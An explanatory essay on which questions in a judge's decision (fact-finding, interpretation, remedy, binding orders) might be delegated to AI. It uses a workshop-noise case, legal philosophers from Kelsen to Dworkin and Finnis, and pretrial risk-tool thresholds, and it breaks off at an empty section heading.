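# Which parts of a judge's decision can be delegated to AI: questions of information and questions of authority

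## What a judge decides

A judge is a public official who decides legal disputes and whose decisions the state enforces. To reach a ruling, a judge must decide what happened between the parties, what the law is, and what should follow. Judges have long had help with these decisions from clerks, expert witnesses and textbooks. Some now also use artificial intelligence (AI), and lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much of a decision a judge may delegate to it. One proposal is to let AI systems settle the questions that information can settle and leave to humans those that only someone with authority can settle.

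Judges spend much of their time on work other than deciding cases. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, describes an "invisible labor" of managing staff, ordering the queue of cases and coping with old computer systems. Isabela Ferrari is a federal judge in Brazil, where, by the article's figures, a judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day. The article sorts the uses of AI in courts into core judicial functions, court management and dealings with the public. The argument about authority mostly concerns the core functions, which a small case can illustrate.

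### A claim about a noisy workshop

Suppose that a woman in an English town lives next to a joiner's workshop and sues the joiner over noise at night. She says he ran his planer and dust extractor past eleven on about forty nights between January and June. He admits to working late on ten nights, all during one large order, and says he always stopped by half past ten. She has a diary and phone recordings, and he has invoices and the word of an employee. The council's planning permission for the workshop forbids "the use of machinery at night" but does not define night. The woman wants money for the months of lost sleep and an order to keep the machines off at night.

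The judge first has to decide what happened. Lawyers call this fact-finding. The judge uses evidence from documents, recordings and witnesses to choose which disputed events to treat as having occurred. A standard of proof sets how probable a disputed fact must be before a court treats it as established. In an English civil case the fact need only be more likely than not, so if the judge thinks the diary is probably right, the court treats the forty nights as established for the purposes of the case.

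A judge also has to interpret the law, which means determining what a legal rule or text means. The neighbour relies on the law of nuisance, a body of judge-made rules against unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land. The planning condition does not decide that claim by itself, but it affects what a neighbour must put up with, so the judge has to determine when "night" begins and whether a dust extractor is "machinery". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* reports no consensus among scholars on the basic aim of interpretation, which might be to find the ordinary meaning of the words, what the lawmakers intended, or something else.

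Applying the rule to the facts means deciding whether this much noise, at this hour, through this wall, on this many nights, was unreasonable. Courts weigh how loud the noise was, how long it lasted, how often it occurred and what sort of district it is. Two judges who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the noise was unreasonable.

If the joiner loses, the judge must choose a remedy, which is what the court will do about the wrong. The remedy may be damages, which are a payment of money, or an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. The judge has discretion over the injunction, meaning that the law allows a choice among several outcomes. The judge could ban machines after nine, ban them after ten, or allow work until eleven if the joiner lines the wall. The judge might also refuse an injunction and award more money instead. Discretion has limits,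 and a higher court would overturn a permanent ban on all woodwork, but within those limits it will not usually call one choice right and the rest wrong.

Finally, the judge makes an order, which might require the joiner to keep the machines off between ten at night and seven in the morning and to pay the neighbour £3,000. Until then the parties had competing opinions about the joiner's duties. The order imposes a definite duty, and the joiner can be fined or imprisoned for defying it. It has this effect because the judge holds conferred authority, a power to bind others that comes from a legal rule, an appointment or the parties' consent. A law professor without that authority could write an identical or better judgment, but nobody would have to obey it.

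The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought the whole legal system has this double character. *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication* describes a legal act as applying the law above it and creating law for the level below. A statute applies the constitution. A court's decision applies the statute and is itself law for the officials who carry it out. On this view, the noise order partly states what the law already required of the joiner and partly creates a small new piece of law addressed to them.

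The joiner can appeal the order, which means asking a higher court to correct the decision. Appeal judges are generally readier to overturn a reading of the law than a finding about what happened or a choice of remedy. Once the appeals run out, the decision is final, so the parties cannot fight the same dispute again, even if the judge miscounted the nights. If an appeal court rules that "night" in such a condition begins at ten, its ruling becomes a precedent, a decision on a point of law that lower courts must follow in later cases.

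### What language models can do in a case like this

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models. Developers train these models on large amounts of text until they can predict the next words with some accuracy, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Ferrari and colleagues distinguish this "generative" AI, which produces new text, from the older "predictive" kind, which classifies cases or forecasts outcomes from patterns in past data. A generative model chooses words using learned probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers, which is awkward in a court.

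According to Ferrari and colleagues, such models already help judges by summarising long files, comparing legal concepts, building timelines from complicated facts, finding inconsistencies in testimony, suggesting questions for expert witnesses and drafting opinions. In the noise case, a model could compare the diary with the phone recordings and the joiner's invoices, mark every night on which they conflict, collect earlier rulings on workshop noise and draft the judgment. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) also says that AI systems can produce reasoned draft decisions, and charts that connect each piece of evidence to the legal rule it bears on. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, recalls that in 2023 Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal described asking ChatGPT to summarise an area of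 law and putting the result in a judgment. Birss already knew the answer, so he could check it. In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom discussed in two opinions how language models might help find the ordinary meaning of words.

The models also "hallucinate", meaning that they produce plausible statements with no basis. In law, these are often citations to cases that don't exist. *Metis AI* (2026) gives the example of the *Avianca* litigation of 2023, in which lawyers filed briefs with invented citations that looked like competent research until someone tried to find the cases. According to the paper, AI's suitability for legal tasks falls steeply from document review to judicial reasoning. Interpretation lies between the two, and whether AI is suited to it is disputed. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) examined experiments in which other scholars had used language models to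 read contracts and statutes, and found the results brittle and often arbitrary. It concluded in January 2026 that the models were not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Part of its criticism concerns reliability, which may improve with newer models. The article also questions whether the method measures what its supporters think it does, a problem that could remain even if the results became more consistent.

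Whether a model assists the judge or decides in the judge's place also depends on how the court uses its output. The model assists if the judge remains free to accept, change or ignore the output, as when the judge checks the model's timeline against the diary and corrects it. The court delegates the question if it adopts the timeline as its finding and no human decides the question afresh. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) explores "simulated judgments", a form of assistance that comes much closer to delegation. A language model contributes to the opinion itself, while the human judge keeps ultimate control over what the court accepts as known and remains responsible for the decision.

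### Two kinds of question

An epistemic question (from the Greek word for knowledge) is one whose answer is fixed before anyone rules on it, so information can settle it. One example is how many nights the planer ran past eleven. The court may get the number wrong, and better recordings would bring it closer to the right one, but the judge's ruling cannot change how many nights there were.

A constitutive question is one that has no answer, or several permitted ones, until someone with authority decides it. An example is the hour at which the machines must stop from now on. Nine o'clock and ten o'clock would both be lawful, and even a perfect record of the noise that came through the wall would not settle which is right. If the judge writes "ten", ten becomes the answer. Much of a judge's work mixes constitutive questions with questions whose answers can be found out, and a mixed question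 must be separated into its parts before anyone can say who should answer each one.

The thesis examined here is that courts may delegate epistemic questions (questions of information) to AI, not just use it to help answer them, while constitutive questions (questions of authority) need a human with authority. The thesis makes two claims, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. The first is that a court can separate the information work and delegate it without damaging the rest of the decision. The second is that the authority must belong to a human.

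*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) divides the participants in the debate over a right to a human decision into "humanists" and "machinists". Humanists often argue that AI is too opaque to give a losing party the kind of explanation that a decision requires. Machinists reply that most humanist principles support, at most, a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Cox gives a reason to doubt the argument about explanation, so the humanist case may have to rest on something else, such as the human-centred position that being judged by a human has value apart from the quality of the outcome. Functionalism, the view that whatever performs a judge's functions well enough may serve as a judge, is on the machinist side. The American jurist Jerome Frank asked whether judges are human and answered that they are incurably so. According to Lucy (2023), a number of jurists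 today would instead ask whether judges must be human, and would answer that they need not be.

### Other names for the same divide

No single text seems to have introduced the words "epistemic" and "constitutive" to the debate about AI and courts. Writers have drawn similar distinctions under several names, and the closest match in wording comes from Soames, a philosopher of language who was not discussing AI. His *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation* (2011) describes two tasks of legal interpretation. The "epistemological" task is to find out what the law already is, as a result of what legislatures, courts and other authorities have done. The "constitutive" task is to give an authoritative judgment that itself helps determine what the law is.

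Soames wants courts to do as little of the constitutive task as they can. Under his proposed rule, a judge applies existing law unless it leads to conflicting outcomes, no outcome, or a patently absurd outcome that nobody foresaw. The judge may change the law only in those cases, and only by the smallest modification that removes the defect and serves the lawmakers' discernible purposes as far as possible. So for Soames, even the constitutive task requires the judge to find something out. His distinction is also narrower than the one defined above, because it concerns the content of the law, whereas the hour in the noise order need not change the law for anyone except the joiner. Kelsen's view of a decision as law for the level below covers that hour more easily.

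Other writers draw somewhat different distinctions. Re and Solow-Niederman contrast "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", which prefers standard rules, and they expect AI to push courts towards the second. These are two ways of running a court, and a legislature could move a question from the first to the second by replacing a judge's discretion with a table. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's division between normative decisions, such as which career would be best for someone, and non-normative ones, such as which stock will bring the highest return. The article concludes that when to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values in it, not on the stakes or how personal the decision is. The workshop case fits this conclusion, since little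 is at stake compared with a murder trial, yet the judge still has to choose an hour.

*Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* separates an "operational decision", which a machine can propose, from "normative legitimacy", which depends on people being able to understand a decision and object to it. It adds that a human overseer needs "epistemic authority" of their own. If that is correct, a judge who delegates every question of information to AI may be unable to decide the questions of authority properly.

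Avery borrows the terms "easy" and "hard" problems from the philosophy of consciousness. The easy problems of AI in law, such as accuracy and transparency, are those for which we can at least imagine a solution. The hard problem is whether law made by an AI would have the legitimacy of law made by people, even if the AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. This distinction is close to the one between information and authority, but the two differ on fairness. Several reasonable definitions of a fair algorithm conflict, so a system that does better on one can do worse on another. Avery still counts fairness among the easy problems, with some qualification, because workable responses are conceivable, such as making policy choices in public and revisiting them over time. *Metis AI* starts from the same conflict and concludes that society has to choose a definition and cannot delegate the choice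 to an algorithm.

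## Telling a question of information from a question of authority

The number of late nights is clearly a question of information, and the stopping hour is clearly a question of authority. It is harder to classify whether the noise was unreasonable, or when "night" begins. The thesis about delegation is of little use in a real case without a way to classify such questions.

### Sorting a question

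The first check is whether something fixes the answer before the judge rules, so that it would have been the same if the judge had ruled the other way. What happened in the workshop fixes the number of nights, and the text of the planning condition fixes whether it contains the words "at night". A prediction can also pass, since how much a lining would quieten the neighbour's bedroom depends on the wall and the lining, not on the judge's opinion. The stopping hour fails because nothing fixes it until the judge rules.

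A court with complete information would have a recording of every night, the minutes of every planning meeting, all the statutes and judgments, and time to study them. The parties could then no longer argue about the number of nights, but they could argue as fiercely as before about the hour. It does not matter that no court will ever have so much information. If the neighbour has lost her diary for March, perhaps nobody will ever learn how often the planer ran late that month, but it did so some definite number of times. A question of information remains one, rather than becoming a question of authority, even if nobody can answer it and the court has to rule anyway.

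It also helps to consider how the loser could complain. The joiner can say that the finding of forty nights is mistaken and that there were twenty-five. He can also say that the ten o'clock rule will hurt his business or that eleven would have been kinder, but he can't call the rule mistaken unless ten was outside the judge's powers.

These checks give an unclear result on a mixed question. Complete information would settle how loud the planer was and how often it ran, but the parties might still disagree about how much noise a neighbour must put up with. Splitting the question and running the checks on each part solves this.

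### The test in symbols

A question of information has a true answer that does not depend on the court's ruling. The court errs when its ruling differs from that answer, so rulings on this type of question have an error rate. Suppose that courts decided a thousand disputes about late-night noise, and hidden microphones later showed that eighty of the findings were wrong. The error rate would be 8 per cent. Better evidence could lower it, and one could run a machine on the same disputes and compare its error rate with the courts'.

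A constitutive question has a set *S* of permitted answers instead of such a *t*, and the only error is to give an answer *r* outside that set (*r* ∉ *S*). In the workshop case, *S* includes the lawful stopping hours but not a permanent ban on woodwork. A machine that knew everything would always choose an answer in *S*, but it could not work out from its knowledge which one to choose.

Existing law largely determines which answers belong to *S*, so finding the limits of a judge's choice is mostly a question of information. An AI system could in principle identify which orders an appeal court would overturn and leave the judge to choose among the rest.

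*S* can be large or small. Strang (2005), in *The Role of the Common Good in Legal and Constitutional Interpretation*, calls law "determinate" when it limits a case to one outcome, "underdeterminate" when it leaves a limited range, and "indeterminate" when it sets no limit. Many writers use "indeterminacy" more loosely, to mean that more than one outcome is permitted even when the law is fully known, and this looser sense is more convenient. When *S* has a single member, that member is *t*, and the question is epistemic.

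Strang's example is a town that bans vehicles from its park because teenagers have been driving through it. An ambulance drives in to rescue a tennis player who has had a heart attack, and a zealous prosecutor charges the driver. The ban plainly covers someone who drives to the tennis court out of laziness. It may or may not cover a go-cart, and applying it to the ambulance would make most people uneasy. Even here, Strang says, the judge cannot rule for Mickey Mouse or toss a coin. The formula doesn't explain why tossing a coin would be wrong, since both "guilty" and "not guilty" may lie within *S*. The law limits which answers a judge may give, but it also regulates how the judge may reach one, and an appeal court can overturn a permitted answer because of how the judge reached it.

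Mixed questions fit the same scheme. Suppose the law fixes the most noise a neighbour must tolerate only to within a range. If the noise was worse than anything in that range, as it would be with a planer running at three every morning, it is unreasonable on any permitted view, and information is enough to settle the question. The judge's authority is needed only when the noise falls within the range. So the same legal question can be epistemic in one case and partly constitutive in another. Placing noise on a single scale is a simplification, since loudness, hour and frequency do not add up to one number.

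### Final rulings and mistaken ones

A ruling that nobody can appeal looks constitutive, because from then on the answer is whatever the court said. Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1953 that his court was infallible only because it was final. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that remarks of this kind confuse being final with being infallible. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a game in which the players keep score themselves and later appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The players' own opinions of the score then have no official standing, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says it is, and this is the game an umpire describes when he insists that a pitch is nothing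 until he calls it.

In symbols, *r* can be final even when *r* ≠ *t*. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that Hart accepted that courts make rules where the existing ones run out, but denied that this turns judging into scorer's discretion. He also saw that if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players keep accepting the results, they are eventually playing a different game. Similarly, a court that kept ignoring the facts in its findings, and had those findings accepted, would in time turn a question of information into a question of authority. Most people would consider that a corruption of the court.

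The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction between senses of the word "discretion". A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has to use judgment, and may have the last word, but he can still pick the wrong men. If he is ordered to take any five, no choice of five would be wrong. Lawyers use "discretion" for both situations, so a statute that gives a judge "discretion" doesn't by itself show that the question is constitutive.

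### How a ruling can create an answer

Kelsen's *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) explains why some answers must wait for a ruling. On his account, a statement such as "a body expands when heated" is true because experience confirms it, but a norm, meaning a rule or command about what ought to happen, is neither true nor false. A norm is valid only if a higher norm authorised someone to make it. A bandit who demands money may be able to enforce the demand, but nobody has a duty to comply. A father's instruction to his child is binding even if he lacks the power to enforce it.

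Kelsen says that in some moral systems a person can derive a particular norm from a general one by reasoning, as when "do not hurt your neighbour" follows from "love your neighbour". In law, by contrast, the higher norms establish who may make the lower ones and by what procedure, and somebody then has to make them by an act of will. A court's decision, which Kelsen calls an individual norm, gets its validity from the norms above it, and this chain of norms ends in an assumption that people ought to obey whoever laid down the first constitution.

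On this account, a judge can reach *S* by reasoning from the law of nuisance, but that reasoning cannot produce the order. Kelsen described the rule a court applies as a frame with several possible contents, and he thought the law offers no method for identifying one as correct. In Paulson's account of the theory, the legal scholar lists the possible readings and the official then chooses one. This is close to the division of labour now proposed between an AI system and a judge.

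A question is epistemic if there was a truth for the ruling to match, and the number of late nights passes that test even though the judge's finding is binding. If the judge finds forty late nights, the joiner owes what he would owe for forty, even if there were really twenty-five. Kelsen went further than the test allows when he held that a court "creates" the facts of a case, because the law attaches consequences only to facts that a court has established. He was right about the effect of the finding, but every ruling changes the parties' legal position, whatever question it answers, so that effect can't show which kind of question the judge was answering.

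The other claim concerns the frame. Kelsen sat on Austria's Constitutional Court until 1930, and Techet (2025) recounts that political attacks on the court's "activism" led him to the more radical view that a judge can make new law even outside the range of possible readings. If that is right, a ruling outside *S* is still law until a higher court overturns it, and a ruling by the highest court may be permanent. The formula still holds under Hart's distinction, because a ruling can be both wrong and final.

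### Reasonable choices that reason does not dictate

Thomas Aquinas's term *determinatio* describes the judge's choice better than "an act of will", which makes it sound arbitrary. In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian distinguished between laws that follow from moral principles as conclusions and laws that make a general principle specific. He called the second process *determinatio*. For example, the principle that wrongdoers should be punished does not settle which punishment they should receive, just as a builder who knows that a house must have some shape still has to decide on one.

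The idea is central to the legal philosopher John Finnis's account of law. In *On "The Critical Legal Studies Movement"* (1985), he gives the example of an architect commissioned to build a maternity hospital. The commission guides every decision and rules out most buildings, yet many different hospitals would fulfil it. When people call a decision justified, Finnis says, they may mean that reason required it or only that it was not unreasonable. An order to stop at ten can be justified only in the second sense.

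Finnis returns to the subject in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* (1990), using speed limits as an example. Driving at more than ten miles an hour exposes other people to risk. A community could decide that this risk is too great, set the limit at ten and accept the drawbacks. Finnis thinks reason gives us no ground for criticising that community, or one that allows sixty. Facts about reaction times and injuries are relevant to the choice but don't settle it. Once a community has chosen a limit, a court can use it to judge a particular driver. Answering a constitutive question can thus make later questions epistemic. Once the order against the joiner sets ten o'clock as the limit, whether his planer was running at twenty past ten on a certain Tuesday is a question of fact.

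Ruth Chang argues that such options are not simply tied. The Tech Policy Press article illustrates her argument with a choice between becoming an accountant and becoming a musician, where neither career seems better overall. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice, so an extra $500 a year should decide the matter in favour of accountancy, but it need not. The two careers must therefore be related in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which Chang calls being "on a par". The nine and ten o'clock orders may also be on a par. Allowing the joiner three late evenings a year would improve the nine o'clock order for him without obviously making it better than the ten o'clock one.

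Chang says that people who face options on a par can commit themselves to one, and that the commitment gives them a reason they did not have before. The article compares ordinary decision-makers to detectives and those who face hard choices to authors. The comparison fits a court imperfectly, because the musician is choosing for herself, while a judge who picks ten o'clock commits two other people and perhaps, through precedent, many more. The judge therefore needs authority as well as willingness to commit. The idea of parity leaves open whether that authority has to be human.

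### Dworkin's case for right answers

This assumes that *S* often has more than one member. Dworkin argued instead that a mature legal system contains one right answer even to most hard cases, so a judge who decides when "night" begins is finding that answer. If he was right, few legal questions are constitutive, and information could settle far more of a judge's work than it seems to.

Dworkin's argument starts from the claim that law consists of principles as well as rules. Strang retells the standard example, *Riggs v. Palmer*, which a New York court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer murdered his grandfather to stop him from changing a will that favoured Elmer. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused Elmer the inheritance on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. A lawyer who thinks that law is only enacted rules has to say that the judges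 invented an exception. Dworkin could say that the principle was already part of the law, and that Elmer had no right to the estate even before the court ruled.

To show how principles might yield a single answer, Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited skill and patience and works out the theory that best fits and justifies the whole of the existing law. The right answer is the one that follows from that theory. Real judges cannot do this, but an answer can exist even if nobody can find it, just as the planer ran some number of times in March even though the pages for that month are lost. Dworkin thought that in a legal system with thousands of statutes and precedents, two rival theories would hardly ever fit and justify the law equally well.

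Dworkin also pointed out that people go to court to claim rights they say they already have, as the neighbour does. If the law had no answer about this kind of noise until the judge gave one, the joiner would have to pay £3,000 for breaching a duty that did not exist when he switched on the planer. Dworkin insisted that "there is no right answer" is a claim about the law that needs its own argument. A judge's uncertainty between the neighbour and the joiner does not show that neither is right. In the sorting test, then, being stuck is poor evidence that *S* has two members.

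Finnis accepts much of this. He thinks that even Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, would fail to find the best answer, so his argument doesn't rely on scepticism about values or on the limits of real judges. Dworkin ranks answers on two scales, how well they fit existing law and how morally sound they are. Suppose that reading "night" as starting at ten fits the precedents best, eleven comes next and sunset last, while sunset is the most morally sound because it protects children's sleep. Nothing then makes ten or sunset the better answer overall. Finnis compares the search for one to a search for the American novel that is "most romantic and shortest".

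Dworkin first proposed that an answer must fit the law well enough, and that the soundest of the answers that do is the right one. Finnis asks how well an answer must fit. Rival answers to that question would also need to be ranked by fit and soundness, and so on without end. Dworkin later spoke of a "balance" of political virtues. Finnis replies that without a common measure, balancing can only mean keeping every relevant factor in mind and then choosing, which in the highest court means taking a vote. He thinks judges feel they have found the answer because, after any choice, the reasons for the chosen option tend to look weightier than before.

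Finnis's position is stronger than the test requires. The philosopher Koons points out that one can deny that all options fall into a single ranking and still compare a great many of them. That weaker view is enough for *S* to have several members in some cases, and it still allows many answers to be ruled out.

A more technical dispute concerns a proof Dworkin offered and when a legal proposition counts as false. Very roughly, if courts treat a noise as a nuisance only when it is one beyond doubt, then every noise either is or is not a nuisance, and the gap disappears. But "beyond doubt" has borderline cases too. An article on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog concludes that the proof only moves the doubtful zone further back than Hart supposed.

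Dworkin's case is strongest on liability and on the meaning of legal texts. The sorting test cannot refute it there, because asking whether complete information would end a dispute about "night" is more or less asking whether Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, would reach an answer. His case is much weaker on quantities, since it is hard to believe that any theory of law, however good, could show that a stop at ten is better than a stop at a quarter past. Some constitutive questions therefore remain even on a generous reading of Dworkin, and somebody must still make the answer binding, as Kelsen pointed out.

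Even if there were a right answer, that would not be enough to justify delegation. A hidden microphone can show how often a court or a machine gets the number of nights wrong, but no instrument can show how often either misreads the word "night". P(*r* ≠ *t*) would have a value, but we could estimate it only by asking other lawyers, whose opinions are what is in dispute. A developer who said that a system makes fewer mistakes than judges on such questions would have no independent way to show it.

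### Disagreement and prediction

Whether judges disagree about a question doesn't show which kind of question it is. Finnis, agreeing with Dworkin, calls disagreement "a mere fact about people" that has no logical bearing on who is right. One judge may believe the diary and find forty late nights while another finds twenty-five, but their disagreement doesn't change the true number. Agreement doesn't show that a question is one of information, either. Every judge in a county might stop machines at ten out of habit, and ten would still be only one of several permitted hours.

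How disagreement responds to information is more revealing. Suppose that twenty judges read the file on the workshop and later hear the phone recordings. If their estimates of the number of nights converge, the recordings gave them information they lacked. If their preferred stopping hours still vary as much as before, the hour is probably a matter of choice. The remaining disagreement doesn't prove this, since Dworkin could answer that some of the judges had reasoned badly.

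Predictions can mislead in a similar way. Lucy describes work by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, who trained a program on the words and phrases in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and reported that it predicted the outcomes with 79 per cent accuracy on average. That figure measures how often the forecasts matched *r*, and doesn't show what *t* was or whether there was one. A program could forecast a particular judge's favourite stopping hour almost perfectly even if no hour were correct.

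The same question can be epistemic for one person and constitutive for another. The joiner's insurer wants to know what this judge will order, and can learn that from a good enough forecast. The judge cannot decide what to order by forecasting it. In discussing Hart's reply to the sceptics who reduced law to prediction, Finnis makes the related point that a judge who punishes treats the rule as a guide and its breach as the reason for punishing.

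Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, applies this distinction to AI. He imagines a program, also named Hercules, that forecasts legal outcomes better than the best lawyers, and asks whether it would make lawyers obsolete. He answers that it would not, because a lawyer who looks to the law for moral guidance still has to choose among the available readings. That choice takes moral judgment, which Davis finds much harder to imagine in a computer than description or prediction. His argument depends on what computers can do, so it is weaker than one based on authority. Davis allows that a program that could also make moral judgments might displace both lawyers and judges.

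### The workshop case sorted

| Question in the workshop case | What could settle it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| How many nights did the planer run past eleven? | What happened in the workshop | Epistemic |
| How loud was it in the neighbour's bedroom? | The sound levels on those nights | Epistemic |
| Are forty late nights more likely than not? | The evidence, under a standard of proof that the law has already set | Epistemic (choosing the standard was constitutive) |
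| Is a dust extractor "machinery"? | Ordinary usage, unless the purpose of the condition points the other way | Epistemic |
| What hour did the councillors have in mind for "night"? | Minutes and memories, if they had any hour in mind | Epistemic |
| When does "night" begin under the condition? | Usage and purpose narrow the range, and a ruling may have to do the rest | Mixed (epistemic if Dworkin is right) |
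| Was the noise unreasonable? | Facts about the noise, plus a view of what neighbours must tolerate | Mixed |
| By how much would a lining quieten the bedroom? | The wall and the lining | Epistemic |
| How much money should the neighbour get for lost sleep? | The extent of the loss is a fact, but sleep has no market price | Mixed |
| Should there be an injunction, or more money instead? | The judge's choice, within legal limits | Constitutive |
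| At what hour must the machines stop? | The judge's choice, within legal limits | Constitutive |
| Does the joiner have a definite duty to stop at that hour? | The order, once the judge has made it | Constitutive |
| Did the joiner later break the order? | What he did, compared with what the order requires | Epistemic |

Counting the rows of each kind would give a poor idea of how the work divides. The epistemic questions would take up most of the hearing, while the judge could decide the stopping hour in a minute. There are few mixed questions, but one of them, whether the noise was unreasonable, determines whether the neighbour wins.

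A question can also move from one row to another when someone with authority acts. If the council rewrites its condition to forbid machinery "after 10 p.m.", the judge no longer has to decide when "night" starts and only needs to read the document.

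## Facts, risks and standards of proof

Courts seldom know for certain what happened or what a defendant is likely to do, although these seem the easiest questions to delegate because their answers don't depend on the ruling. The judge in the workshop case has to estimate how probable it is that the planer ran late on forty nights, then compare that estimate with a threshold, the standard of proof. Better evidence improves the estimate, but the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

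### Deriving the standard of proof

Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the claim against a defendant is true. If the court finds against the defendant, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and this wrongful finding has a cost, C1. If the court finds for the defendant, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, and this wrongful acquittal (or, in a civil case, wrongful dismissal of the claim) costs C2. Multiplying each cost by its probability gives the expected cost of each ruling. Finding against the defendant has the lower expected cost when

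(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2

Adding *p* × C1 to both sides gives C1 < *p* × (C1 + C2), so the court should find against the defendant when

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the civil standard of "more likely than not". If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and writers often interpret his remark as this ten-to-one ratio. Courts generally refuse to put a number on the criminal standard of proof.

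Suppose that *p* is 0.7 for the forty late nights. The joiner loses the neighbour's civil claim, but if he also faced a criminal charge that depended on the same nights, the court should acquit him. Both decisions could be right even if the two courts agreed about all the evidence.

Estimating *p* is epistemic, although *p* describes how well the evidence supports the claim, and the planer in fact either ran late or didn't. Nobody can check a single estimate of 0.7, but a long series is easier to check. An estimator is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the claims it rates at 70 per cent turn out to be true. No series of cases could show that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so setting the ratio is constitutive. For trials, lawmakers and higher courts have already set the standard, and a trial judge only applies it. In decisions about risk, the law often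 leaves the judge to decide how much risk is too much.

### One risk tool, two thresholds

Judges in the United States decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant may go free until trial. They may release the defendant on a promise to return, set cash bail (a sum the defendant must deposit to get out), or order detention. Some courts give the judge a score from a risk tool, which uses facts such as age and past convictions to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a new crime.

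In a hypothetical example, a tool sorts 1,000 defendants into four groups. If released, 400 of them have a 5 per cent risk of missing court, 300 have a 15 per cent risk, 200 have a 30 per cent risk and 100 have a 60 per cent risk. The tool is perfectly calibrated, so 185 people would miss court if the judge released everyone. Ash County and Elm County have identical defendants and use the same tool. Ash County considers it as bad to detain someone who would have returned to court as to release someone who misses court, so its threshold for detention is a 50 per cent risk. Elm County considers a missed court date three times as bad as a needless detention, so its threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent.

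| | Ash County | Elm County |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for detention | 50% | 25% |
| People detained | 100 | 300 |
| Detained people who would have come back | 40 | 180 |
| Released people who miss court | 125 | 65 |
| Mistakes of both kinds | 165 | 245 |

Elm County detains three times as many people as Ash County on the same forecasts. It also makes more mistakes in total, but that total treats a missed court date and an unnecessary detention as equally bad, as Ash County does. Elm County counts each missed court date three times, which gives its own policy a score of 375 and Ash County's 415, where lower is better. A developer who reports only an overall error rate is therefore making a judgment about where the threshold should be.

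Some tools keep the two parts separate. Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that the scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction converts them into a recommendation using a local framework that reflects its circumstances and values.

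Recommendations affect judges even when the forecast stays the same. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, also reports that judges' decisions changed when recommendations were added to the same predictions. Whoever writes the local framework therefore influences the constitutive part of the decision, and needs the authority to do so.

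### How well the tools predict

Researchers have tested forecasts about defendants much more than AI findings about past events. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, argue that legal AI is easiest to evaluate when people can identify the correct answer and the system has the relevant information. The number of late nights has a correct answer, but there is usually no recording to establish it. A forecast of whether a released defendant will come to court is easier to check, because the court records whether the defendant appears.

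*Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi published in March 2026, separates three questions that people often confuse: how well the tools predict, whether they predict better than judges, and whether judges decide better with the tools' advice. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

The usual measure of how well a tool predicts is the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who later misses court than to a randomly chosen one who appears. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. According to the review, Desmarais and colleagues found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA, so these tools rank such a pair correctly roughly two times in three. Fazel and colleagues found values between 0.57 and 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of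 more than 500 people.

The AUC does not depend on any threshold, so it measures only the epistemic part of the decision. But a tool that overstated every risk by half would still rank defendants in the same order and have the same AUC. A court that applied the formula to its scores would detain too many people. The court therefore needs to know whether the tool is calibrated, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies include this information.

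Most tools in use are closer to weighted checklists than to modern AI. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) cites evidence that models short enough to fit on a page can match the accuracy of complex ones, and that models of reoffending need retraining when used in a new jurisdiction. Newer systems cannot extract information that is not in the records. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), researchers added a language model's forecasts to data on sentenced defendants. Neither the forecasts nor criminal history helped to explain who reoffended in that dataset.

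### Judges against the tools

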